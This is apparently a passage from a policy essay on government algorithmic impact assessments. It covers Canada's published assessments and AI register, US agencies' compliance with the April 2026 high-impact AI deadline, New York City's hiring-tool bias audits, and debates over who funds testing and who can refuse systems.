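Tests can also produce evidence against the practice a tool supports. The Dane County trial, for example, suggested that bail rarely changed what defendants did, which is useful to anyone who wants to abolish cash bail. But that finding was a by-product, and an agency that designs its own test has no reason to look for such evidence.

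The San José assessment covered more than a test of the software would have. Residents discussed high rents and long waiting lists for shelters, and asked whether the city was doing enough about them. The city stopped looking for lived-in vehicles because of public opposition, a decision that didn't depend on how often the software mistook an empty van for someone's home. If the assessment had considered only accuracy, residents might never have had that debate. This supports the abolitionists' view that some decisions about a tool should come before any measurement, but it also shows that an assessment can allow such a debate.

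### What Canada's published assessments contain

Canada has required assessments for longer than most governments, so its record is a fair test of what a mandate achieves. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. Kaye's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) reports that departments had published 22 by August 2024, nearly half of them for systems at the immigration department.

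Canada's first federal register of AI systems, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems at 42 organisations. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found few completed assessments among them. It also cites a separate count in which 4 per cent of 303 automated tools had a public government assessment. That is about 12 tools, fewer than the 22 assessments public in 2024, so the count probably missed some assessments or covered different tools.

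These figures do not show how many departments broke the rules. About 86 per cent of the systems on the register are for government employees, and many of them search, translate or summarise documents. Amendments in 2023 extended the directive to internal services, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, but a department needs an assessment only if the system helps to make a decision. Forty-four per cent of the systems on the register were still in development. An outsider often cannot tell from the register whether a system needed an assessment or had one.

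The register also contains little about the people who use the systems. For example, Canada's border agency has a tool that draws on 28 banks of personal information to rank possible matches for travellers' names and raise security flags. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the tool's entry about how officers review those flags. Entries for other systems rarely explain how staff learn to interpret the output or recognise mistakes.

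One of the immigration department's assessments is more informative. The department uses an algorithm to sort visitor visa applications by complexity and to approve the eligibility of some applicants automatically. Officers screen those applicants for other problems, and only an officer can refuse anyone. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the published assessment and found that only 9 of its 65 risk questions asked for a long written answer.

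According to the assessment, officers do not learn the system's rules or receive its analysis of an application. This is a sensible precaution against automation bias, because officers cannot defer to a score they never see. But the system can still affect officers by changing which cases they get. If 300 of every 1,000 applications deserve refusal and the system approves 400 of the others, the share that deserves refusal rises from 30 per cent of all applications to 50 per cent of those left for officers. Officers who get used to weak applications might start to doubt good ones too. The department could test for this effect by giving officers the same files in two queues, one with the easy cases and one without.

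Outside experts did not examine this either. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the system and called its approach "excellent, simple and clear", but Das and colleagues found that the review mainly covered the modelling. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, and the department kept its simpler one because it was easier to explain. This shows that the department and its reviewers thought seriously about the software. The assessment also mentions tests for bias and logs of officers' overrides, but much of this material is not public.

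Systems at Level I, the lowest, need neither outside review nor a human decision. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives an employment insurance system 30 risk points, which puts it at this level. The system finds old claims that a recalculation would not change, so light rules may be reasonable, but a claimant could lose money if it wrongly marked a claim as not worth recalculating.

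The Canadian record gives more support to Selbst's hope for documentation than to the hope that assessments change decisions. Kaye reports that Will Tao, an immigration lawyer, learned from a document published with one assessment that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the department sorted applicants. Lawyers had asked for such documents before with little success. Benoit Deshaies, a Treasury Board official who helps run the process, said the quality of assessments had improved, especially when departments involved lawyers and subject experts as well as programmers. He is judging his own programme, but the extra document that surprised Tao is some evidence that he is right.

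### US agencies at the April 2026 deadline

FedScoop asked 28 US agencies how they had met memorandum M-25-21's deadline of 3 April 2026 for high-impact AI. Its article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, describes 15 of them by name.

| Position in April 2026 | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Reported that they had complied | Labor, Veterans Affairs |
| Reported that it had complied, but listed unfinished steps | NASA |
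| Had duties left to complete | State, Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Reclassified some uses as not high-impact | Energy, EPA |
| Identified no high-impact uses | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration |
| Did not sort its uses by risk | General Services Administration |
| Gave no reply and posted no update | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security |

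The agencies that reported full compliance had very different amounts of work to do. The Department of Labor had one high-impact use, a program that removes personal information from documents. Veterans Affairs had 90 in operation, including software that helps doctors review colonoscopies, and filled in all nine compliance fields for each one. It also retired another four uses or moved them back to development, so the deadline seems to have made at least one large agency reconsider some of its uses.

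A completed inventory field shows only that an agency reported a step, not that the step worked. A NASA spokesperson said that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but NASA's own inventory listed the monitoring plan as unfinished and the independent review as not done.

Reclassifying a use as not high-impact removes the duties altogether. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, and the EPA did it for a records management system. These decisions may well be correct, since general office software seldom determines anyone's rights, but each agency was judging its own use. Waivers were rare, though FedScoop describes one for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

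The largest gaps were at agencies whose decisions carry the highest stakes. The Justice Department, which runs the federal prisons, had not posted an update. Neither had the Department of Homeland Security, whose agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, did not accept that as an excuse. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that agencies had faced similar duties since March 2024. FedScoop published its article within weeks of the deadline, so some of these agencies may have complied later.

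### New York City's hiring audits and local votes on surveillance

New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring tools rather than public decisions about risk, but it is a useful comparison because it makes a test compulsory. The city passed the law in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in the United States. Employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must publish the results.

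The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the tool's selection rate for one group by its highest selection rate for any group. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75.

Few employers published audits at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a study by Groves and colleagues that found only 19 in the first six months. That is very few for a city of more than eight million people, but calculating a compliance rate would require knowing how many employers used such tools. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so an employer that publishes no audit may be breaking the law or may have concluded that it is exempt.

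*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the law does not settle whether the audit has to cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process. The choice can change the result. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, the tool recommends 50 of each, and recruiters then interview 40 of the recommended men and 30 of the recommended women. An audit of the tool would find an impact ratio of 1, meaning no difference between men and women, but an audit of the whole process would find a ratio of 0.75.

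The city's rules also require auditors to rely on data from past use of the tool, which in some circumstances can come from other employers. A new customer could therefore pass the audit using data on other companies' recruiters or applicants. This makes the law cheaper to follow, but such an audit does not show how the customer's own staff will use the tool.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, went further in cutting costs by building software that runs the tests the law requires. They also found problems with the law, including which groups it covers and how reliable the data are. They work for Eticas.ai, which sells audits and so benefits from demand for them, but the software is a real answer to the complaint that small organisations cannot afford to comply. It is limited because calculating selection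 rates is much easier to automate than finding out why a recruiter rejected someone.

Reisman and colleagues describe a 2016 law in Santa Clara County, California, that requires the county's elected board to approve new surveillance technology before anyone uses it. Seattle requires city agencies to disclose surveillance tools and report on their proposed use. By mid-March 2018, however, agencies there had not begun the reports on technology they already had.

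Reisman and colleagues do not count how often the Santa Clara board has refused a request, so the law shows that a board can be given the power to refuse, but not that the power changes much. Even a record of unanimous approvals would be hard to interpret, because the board might approve everything or agencies might drop weak proposals they expect it to refuse. To distinguish between these explanations, a government would have to publish the proposals that agencies withdrew or changed as well as the votes.

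### Where the sides really differ

Reisman and colleagues worry that outside review could become an "unfunded tax on researchers" and on the communities that help them, and that auditors inside an agency could come to serve its interests. They suggest publicly funding an independent body, similar to an inspector general, and paying outside auditors. If developers paid for tests instead, small agencies would save money, but developers would have an interest in choosing easy cases. An independent body could reduce that problem by collecting the developers' money and choosing the researchers.

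People also disagree about who should be able to refuse a system. Those who worry most about delay would leave the decision with the agency, which is accountable for both slow service and bad tools. The AI Now proposal would let the public ask an oversight body or a court to stop a system. Abolitionists would prefer that a legislature ban some uses for everyone. The Canadian and US records support giving outsiders at least some of this power, because both governments let agencies classify their own systems and both records have gaps that outsiders could not resolve.

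The strength of the cost objection depends largely on whether laboratory evidence is enough. If a few months of tests with practitioners are enough, an agency gives up little by waiting. If it has to run a field trial, the delay can last years, and the case for adopting first becomes much stronger. But laboratory tests miss some of the most important effects, such as judges becoming harsher before an election. A lawmaker could ask for more evidence where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty, and accept less where staff can easily correct mistakes.

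When evidence is missing, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire treats an unknown risk as a small one, whereas Green's rule bars the agency from using the tool. The difference matters most for small agencies, whose tests are often too small to be conclusive. With half of its 204 officials, the practitioner test would have only about a 50 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point fall in errors. Green's rule would then make an agency reject a tool that reduces errors by that much about half the time. Allowing tools when tests are inconclusive would let through many harmful ones, because a test that small is just as likely to miss an equally large increase in errors. A government that puts the burden of proof on agencies therefore also has to ensure that someone funds tests large enough to meet it.
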